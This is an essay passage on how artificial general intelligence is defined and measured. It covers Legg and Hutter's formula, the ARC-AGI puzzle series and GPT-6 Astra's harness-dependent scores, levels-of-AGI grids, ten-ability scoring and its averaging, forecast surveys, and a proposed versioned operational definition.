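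To replace a worker completely for months in an ordinary job, a machine has to deal with problems that no engineer can fully list beforehand, such as a client who changes her mind, an instruction that makes no sense, or a colleague on sick leave whose work nobody else understands. If one system could do this in most jobs, it would have about as good a claim to generality as a person has, and its employability would be evidence of general intelligence. But the evidence is only good if a single machine does the jobs without a person there to catch its mistakes, and loose usage leaves out both conditions.

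## How existing tests and scales define general intelligence

A test of general intelligence has to specify which tasks count, how well a machine must do them, and how to combine the results. Four proposals published between 2007 and 2025 differ so much on these points that a machine could do well on one and badly on another.

### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from definitions of human intelligence by psychologists. Most of these, they found, describe an individual that succeeds at something in surroundings it doesn't fully know. They summed this up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned the summary into a formula:

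Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
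- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

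The agent doesn't need language, because it learns the goal from its rewards, as a dog learns from treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, it guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10, although a more complicated rule fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal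 to Occam's razor. It may be wise to try simple explanations first, but it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple environments should make up most of an agent's intelligence.

Suppose E contained only three environments. In the first, the agent earns its reward by pressing the left button, and in the second by alternating between two buttons. The third is chess. One agent is a chess program that can do nothing else. The other is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and repeats whatever worked. (The complexities here are invented, and real ones would be far larger.)

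| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.00098 | 0.325 |

The learner scores more than 300 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below even a very basic learning agent, because Deep Blue would fail to exploit the most trivial pattern outside chess. The formula therefore measures generality in much the sense that the early users of "AGI" meant.

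But if the learner also mastered chess, its score would rise only from 0.325 to 0.326. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this objection to the full formula, under which an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. Much of what we value in intelligent people, like the ability to run a hospital, presumably involves the more complex environments that barely affect the score.

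Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K, an environment's complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra lines, it could go through all the environments in order, find the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print its description. But the extended program would itself be a description of that environment, so the environment's complexity would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can find short programs for an environment, but we can't in general prove that there is no shorter one.

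Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should look for better tests rather than change the definition. The same reasoning supports replacing a failed proxy for general intelligence. Legg and Veness later turned the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using randomly sampled programs as environments.

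Even a perfectly calculated score would depend on the reference machine, because an environment that takes a long program in one computer language may take a short one in another. Suppose the reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes one bit to describe, while "press left" takes 12 bits and "alternate" takes 13. The same chess program now scores 0.5 and the same learner about 0.0003.

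Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. But even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected little effect on highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction almost any ranking is possible. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, with full reward forever, or to hell, with none. A reference machine could give this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happened to choose heaven would then score above 0.999, and one that chose hell below 0.001, whatever else they could do. With the right machine, an agent that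 does nothing comes close to the top score. AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come close to the bottom on another. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one.

The formula also has no passing score and no reference group, such as humans, to compare scores against. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing information from our senses. So the formula defines what makes one agent more intelligent than another, but not when a machine has AGI.

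### Learning from little practice

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks. Roughly, a skill counts for more if the task is far from anything the system has practised, and for less if the system needed a lot of prior knowledge and experience to learn it.

Suppose Ana and Ben play an unfamiliar card game equally well, but Ana has played 10 hands and Ben 10,000. Ana showed more intelligence in Chollet's sense, unless she grew up with a nearly identical game and had little left to learn. A test of skill alone would give them the same score. It would also let a developer get a high score by using unlimited training data.

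Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency in using computing resources out of their definition. They pointed out that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet is mainly concerned with efficiency in using knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, because they start collecting rewards sooner, so the two definitions are closer than they look. They differ more over what machines should be compared with. Chollet thinks a test of general AI should compare them with people and assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as the idea that an object continues to exist when it is hidden.

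The puzzles he designed for this purpose have gone through three versions, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Version | Released | What the test-taker does | Some scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | 20% for the 2020 contest winner, 53.5% for the best approach in the 2024 contest |
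| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, but with several rules at once or in sequence | 24% for the 2025 contest winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% for the best model at launch |

A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and five minutes in the second. Neither version measures efficiency directly, since a machine's score doesn't depend on how much computing it uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

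The third version measures one kind of efficiency. The test-taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, then get through a series of levels. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the machine needed, with the result squared. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation averages the results over all the games and limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than people.

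Quite different machines can therefore get similar scores. A machine that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, while one that matched people on the first four of five levels in every game but failed the last would score 67%.

### New versions and old goalposts

The foundation says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". But it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A sceptic about benchmarks might say that a test designed to be hard for the latest machines can only show that they have failed.

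There was a good reason for the first replacement. The 2020 winner solved a fifth of the puzzles by brute-force search through enormous numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. That was good evidence, years before any chatbot did well, that a machine could solve some of the puzzles without the kind of learning Chollet meant to test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the second version made the test harder for systems that had used more computing power to beat the first.

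The foundation also thinks developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in the first two versions. Its best example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which colour each number stood for. But in its reasoning, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This shows that it knew the puzzles' conventions, but it may not have needed them to find the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* also treats rising scores on the second version as a sign that machines had become better at reasoning. If both explanations are true, nobody knows how much of the rise came from each.

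The timing is stronger evidence that the foundation wasn't just reacting to success. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation had been developing the third version for six months, so it started while the best contest entries were still failing most of the second. Counting actions also brings the test closer to Chollet's 2019 definition, because actions are a form of experience.

Goal-setting is more doubtful. *ARC-AGI-3* lists it among the abilities its games require, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Chollet's definition of intelligence does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Requiring a machine to choose its own purpose would add a condition to that definition. The games only require it to work out what the designers count as winning, which is arguably part of learning any unfamiliar task.

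By the tests for goalpost-shifting described earlier, the first two changes mostly replaced weak proxies. The changes would become suspicious if the foundation could keep making new versions indefinitely, but Chollet set a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That rule also applies to the next version. After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people wouldn't find either easy, so a machine's failure at them wouldn't show that it falls short of an ordinary person.

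### What changed between 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model has to choose what to carry forward in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

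The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The higher score cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained about the original arrangement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing its context greatly raised its score. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges, many news reports, including TNW's own, then compared that score with Astra's 99.9%, although the two models had played under different conditions. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%,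 which is still a remarkable improvement.

The choice of score depends on whether memory counts as part of the system being tested. Human players don't have to forget their earlier reasoning and rely on written notes, so the adapter arguably gives the model an ability every person has. The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

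At the launch, the foundation had said that official scores would not use a harness, because a real AGI wouldn't need help designed for a particular task. Its researchers had seen Claude Opus 4.6 go from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but stay at 0% on another, with a harness that a team had built after studying a few of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both the Standard harness and the adapter. The adapter doesn't contain any strategies for the games, so it isn't the kind of help the original rule was mainly meant to exclude, even though allowing it looks like lowering the bar. The foundation labels both scores and still publishes the one from the harder setup, so readers can apply either standard.

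With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it acknowledges that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. But it doesn't count a top score as proof of AGI, as it had warned at the launch. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and acquiring "any skill a human can" covers far more than games on a grid.

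Astra was more efficient than people if we count actions, but much less efficient if we count money. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Counting actions also leaves out the experience a system had before the test, which Chollet's definition includes. A model trained on thousands of similar games would have had far more relevant practice than a visitor to the testing centre, but its score wouldn't reflect that. The foundation uses private games that differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. In its account of Astra's result, ARC Prize doesn't say how much relevant training the model had.

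*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the main objection to the whole series, which is that it may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. A person who does badly at these games might still be an excellent nurse or historian. The games exclude language and learned knowledge by design, so they can't show whether a machine can combine quick learning with what it knows, as both jobs require. A high score is good evidence of an ability that many earlier models lacked, but not of breadth.

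### A grid of levels

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, classifies systems by performance and by generality, or breadth. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's grid has six levels of performance, with examples the team chose in 2023.

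| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s program that moved imaginary blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
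| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill. A machine that translates from Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish, since most people would score zero. A Competent AGI has to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it can be much better at some of them.

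Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people use a system rather than what it can do. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the levels above it the AI acts as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person guides it, and finally an agent that works by itself. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require them. For example, a hospital that wants doctors to make the decisions could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes high autonomy part of the definition of AGI.

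The grid settles some disputes that a yes-or-no definition makes worse. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the models of 2023 general, and Marcus and Davis called them unreliable, both pairs could have been describing an Emerging AGI. But the lowest level also lets people say that AGI arrived with ChatGPT, and headlines are likely to leave out "Emerging". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects more broadly that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

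In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they treat it as a matter of degree instead. On a list of 100 very different cognitive tasks, one machine might do 55 as well as the median skilled adult, and another might do 95. If "most" means more than half, both are Competent AGI, although the second is far broader. A third machine that does 45 at that level falls short of Competent AGI, but it would be odd to put it in the narrow column with Siri.

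The objection is right, and it is serious for a scale meant to measure generality. The scale has six levels of skill but only two categories of generality, so readers can't use it to tell how much more general this year's model is than last year's. Adding more columns would be easy in principle, but deciding what to count is hard, because someone can turn one task into ten by dividing "writing" into letters, reports, poems and so on.

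Morris and her colleagues knew they had left this open. They asked what proportion of tasks a general system must master, and whether it must always master certain ones, such as learning new skills. They described what a good benchmark should include but did not supply one. Without one, two people could fully accept *Levels of AGI* and still put Astra at different levels.

### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

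In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of these abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and most major IQ tests now draw on it.

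Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% signifying AGI. Evaluators test each ability with tasks such as recalling a story after a delay or working out an unstated rule from feedback.

| Ability, each worth up to 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
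| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores cover only these two models, not Astra or the other systems of 2026. They show that progress was uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, a gap that Hendrycks and his colleagues consider one of the most important.

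"A Definition of AGI" leaves out physical skills, because its score is meant to measure the mind and not the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. It also leaves out economically valuable expertise. A machine could therefore score 100% without being able to do a surgeon's or an electrician's job, and the score doesn't directly predict how many jobs AI will take over. The paper compares a machine with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. It lists abilities to test rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess them by hand and use better tests as they appear. This makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions, but two careful evaluators might give the same model different scores.

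Legg and Hutter had raised the main objection to such tests in 2007. IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker has more than a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. This is a safe assumption about people, because those who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so a few hours of questions reveal a lot about their other abilities. But a developer could build a machine that recognized shapes, continued number series and solved verbal analogies well enough to get a respectable score, yet was useless for anything else.

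The ten abilities are broad enough to make this much harder, and a machine that could do everything on the list would be impressive. But the theory describes how abilities vary among people, and nobody has shown that they vary in the same way among machines. GPT-5's scores suggest that they don't, since it scored perfectly in mathematics but could not form new memories, a combination that would be very rare in an adult.

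### How to average the abilities

Because these scores are uneven, the method of averaging matters. Suppose a machine gets full marks on nine abilities and nothing for storing long-term memories. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and his colleagues use, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is zero. The machine therefore seems close to AGI under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean it gets the same score as a machine with none of the ten abilities.

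Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too lenient because strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory, and learning needs durable long-term memory. Fourati proposes a family of averages with a setting, p, that controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean when p is 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

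He calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages them. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.) He points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%, and takes this as support for the stricter measure. This is weak evidence, because one number is an average of abilities and the other is a share of puzzles solved, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

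The stricter averages have a problem with zeros. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory should make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. In the invented example, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 25%, while a billionth would give about 13%. No memory test could distinguish a millionth from a billionth, so the difference between those results comes entirely from the formula.

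Small improvements from zero also greatly increase the geometric mean. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its true geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. Fourati considers a similar improvement and welcomes the large effect because it rewards developers for fixing the worst weakness. He has a point if long-term memory is holding back everything else. But it is hard to read a score as the distance to general intelligence when one modest improvement can raise it from zero to more than half.

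The disagreement over averages affects intermediate scores more than the definition of AGI itself. Hendrycks and his colleagues require 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks on every ability, whichever average we use. The choice matters when somebody uses the score to say how close AGI is, or proposes a lower pass mark.

Some abilities on the list may also not be necessary. Fourati says that an AI that fails completely at long-term memory or perception can't be considered general. But a deaf mathematician who scores 0 on hearing and speech would have a geometric mean of 0, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If general intelligence means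 reasoning broadly with what one already knows, he kept it, but if it means being able to learn a new job, he lost an essential part of it. Changing how the scores are averaged can't settle which definition is right.

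## What a stable operational definition would need to include

A definition of AGI is operational if it gives a procedure anyone can use to decide whether a machine qualifies. "As smart as a person" isn't operational, and neither is the definition in OpenAI's charter, because neither specifies which people or which tasks. This ambiguity matters because researchers' AGI forecasts differ by decades when little more than the wording changes.

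### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which had 352 respondents. Each round has asked about two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task, and "full automation of labour", which covers every occupation. For both, machines have to be better and cheaper than human workers. The table gives the years by which the respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

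| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The dates for the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

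An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet in every round of the survey it is more than half a century later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why. In 2023, those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This likely influenced their answers, because it probably brought hard cases to mind in a way that the words "every task" don't. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because respondents were told to think about feasibility.

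AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a single year, but part of the 55-year spread comes from how the questions were worded rather than from uncertainty about AI itself.

Even specialists can attach a forecast to the wrong definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rightly warns about the gap. But it describes the every-task question using the wording of Müller and Bostrom's much easier standard, which requires only that a machine match a typical human in most professions. The gap would hardly be surprising if the survey had asked about that easier standard.

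### A concrete definition that wore out

The forecasting site Metaculus tried to avoid such confusion by listing exact tests. Its question about the first "weakly general AI", which dates from 2020, requires a single system to pass four tests. Its question about the "first general AI system" is harder, requiring a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. Forecasters have generally expected this system several years after the weaker one, and unlike the gap in the surveys, this gap makes sense given the harder tests.

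The four tests in the weaker question have all aged, and in different ways.

- The machine must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. The organizers last ran that contest in 2019, so somebody now has to decide what counts as an equivalent.
- It must score 90% on puzzles about pronouns, such as working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." These were a respected test of common sense, but language models got close to that score within a few years.
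- It must do better than three-quarters of candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. GPT-4 managed the score in 2023. But developers train language models on so much of the internet that hardly any could meet the condition about training data, or prove that they had.
- It must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. That was a hard problem for learning programs in 2020. If no language model has an official result, the reason may only be that no laboratory has bothered.

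A machine could be far more capable than anyone had in mind in 2020 and still fail to settle the question. The question set precise tests but couldn't specify in advance what should happen when a contest closed or a condition stopped making sense. A stable definition needs precise rules for such cases as well as a precise pass mark.

### The people and the tasks

A stable operational definition first needs a comparator. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers a definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 43.7% expected one within five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some of them no doubt disagreed about what machines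 can do, but the definition also let each of them imagine a different well-trained person and a different range of tasks.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" can't define anything, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. That is a good reason to specify a comparison group, but not to stop comparing machines with people. Doctors compare a child's height with that of others of the same age, even though children differ. The standard might be the median person who regularly does the task, working without AI. Once it is fixed, nobody can raise it from the typical translator to the best one alive after a machine has met it.

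A stable definition would need to list the range of tasks and specify how to choose test tasks from it. A developer will tend to choose tasks that its model does well, while a skeptic such as Toby Walsh would look for tasks that Astra can't do. We couldn't tell from either selection how much of the whole range Astra covers. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

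Researchers can avoid both kinds of bias by first publishing a long list of tasks and then drawing from it at random. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) comes close to this. It uses more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's register of what people do in each occupation, and over 60,000 evaluations of AI systems' work by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

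Those figures cover only tasks that involve text and that a language model could attempt. If such tasks made up 40% of the register, a 70% success rate on them would show success on only 28% of the register. The register also omits activities people aren't paid for, like following a novel or learning a card game. A definition of general intelligence would need a broader list of tasks but could use the same method.

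### The score

An overall score on many tasks depends on the rule for combining the individual scores. Suppose one machine scores 100% on 90 out of 100 tasks and 0 on the other ten, while another scores 80% on every task. The first has the better average, at 90%. To account for weak performance, Majumdar also defines a measure that is the highest score a machine reaches on all but a permitted share of the tasks. If the permitted share is 5%, the first machine gets 0, because it fails at twice that many tasks, and the second gets 80%. If the permitted share is 10%, the first gets 100% and the second still gets 80%. The threshold and the rule therefore have to be set before testing, because anyone who can choose the rule after seeing the results can choose which machine wins.

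A definition needs a separate condition for reliability, because a machine that has done a task once may not do it again. If a job has 20 steps, and a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will complete all 20 correctly 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. When one mistake ruins the result, that is also its success rate for the whole job. A company that runs the job three times and shows only the best result will make the machine look much more reliable. Establishing high reliability also takes a lot of testing. After *n* independent attempts without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, so showing that a machine fails less than 1% of the time takes roughly 300 attempts without a failure.

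The score should also include tasks that are new to the machine. Otherwise a developer could prepare it for everything on the list, and nobody would know whether it could do anything else. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues from people. Observers discovered this by asking questions when nobody he could see knew the answer. Testers can similarly write tasks after the machine's training has ended and give it the same amount of practice as a person. If the definition requires lasting learning, they also have to test the machine again a week later.

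### The machine under test

The definition must also state how much help the machine may have, including who writes the brief, how many questions it may ask and who catches its mistakes. Otherwise, a machine could get credit for its supervisor's judgement. The machine needn't choose its own purposes, and few employers would want it to.

The harness, the tools and the budget need the same treatment, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. IEEE Spectrum points out that test-takers can look stupid only because they are unfamiliar with the procedure or have trouble perceiving the questions. A harness that removes a machine's memory might have that effect, while one that contains strategies for the test would inflate its score. The fairest arrangement is probably a single harness for every task, finished before its designers see the tasks. People should also be able to identify the system being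 tested. Diario TI notes OpenAI's warning that Astra's published results come from research settings or the developer interface, and that the model may behave differently in ChatGPT, which has different instructions and tools.

Naming one system also prevents people from pooling the achievements of several. Around the time of Brockman's and Huang's announcements, OpenAI released a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had only helped formalize and check it. The proof is therefore weak evidence for a claim about Astra, even if we can learn a good deal about OpenAI from it.

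### The judges, and what they should ignore

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes five questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who gains from it, who decides whether a machine meets it, whether outsiders can check the decision, and who may change it. It compares a definition written by someone who profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". According to The Next Web (2026), Lochmiller runs Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus there. Both men therefore had a commercial interest in the answer, though they could still be right. Critics should have to answer these questions too, since some of them have bets or reputations that depend on the result. Where possible, judges should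 not know which work came from the machine.

A definition should state what judges are to ignore. They should ignore consciousness, because nobody can test for it, and profit and historical effect, because these depend partly on a machine's surroundings. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates ability from effect. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. It separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years. If regulators delayed adoption for a generation, only the second forecast would need revising.

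### A version number

Finally, whoever writes the definition has to publish it before anyone knows the results, and include a rule for changing it. Statisticians who measure inflation also have to change their measure, because shoppers stop buying some of the goods on the official list. They update the list regularly and price the old and new goods over the same period, so they can join the two sets of figures.

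A definition of AGI could work in much the same way. Its maintainers would replace a test only if they had evidence that it no longer measured the ability, such as a machine that passes it but fails new tasks of the same kind. A high score alone would not justify a replacement. The new test would be about equally hard for the comparison group, and the maintainers would run both tests on the same machines. Earlier verdicts would stand under the old version's name. A machine might then meet AGI-2026 but not AGI-2029, and readers could see what had changed and judge whether the reason was good.

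With every blank filled in, a definition might look like this.

| Requirement | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The median person who regularly does the task, working without AI in 2026 |
| Range and sampling | 500 tasks drawn at random from a public list of paid and unpaid mental work |
| Threshold and combining rule | At least as good as the comparator on 90% of the tasks, and on 75% in every major category |
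| Reliability | Success at least as often as the comparator over ten attempts at each task |
| New tasks | 50 tasks written after training ended, with equal practice and a second test a week later |
| Autonomy | The same brief and the same chance to ask questions as a person, but no corrections |
| Harness, tools and budget | One named model and one harness throughout, no more time than a person needs, and costs published separately |
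| Judges | A panel with no stake in the result, which doesn't know whose work it is marking |
| Exclusions | Consciousness, profit, effect on history |
| Version | Published before testing, with a review every three years |

Many of these values are arbitrary, as a voting age of 18 is. Someone could prefer 80% or 95%, or include manual work. But once they had accepted this version, they couldn't quietly switch to another because a machine had done well.

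### GPT-6 Astra under six standards

No one has tested Astra in this way, but several organizations and writers have published verdicts on it. For its review dated 10 September 2026, the AGI Society looked for evidence on each of the tests that researchers have proposed. For some tests it found only results from earlier GPT models, and for others it found that nobody had tested Astra. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. This is weaker than saying that Astra isn't AGI, because Astra might still pass the tests it hasn't taken.

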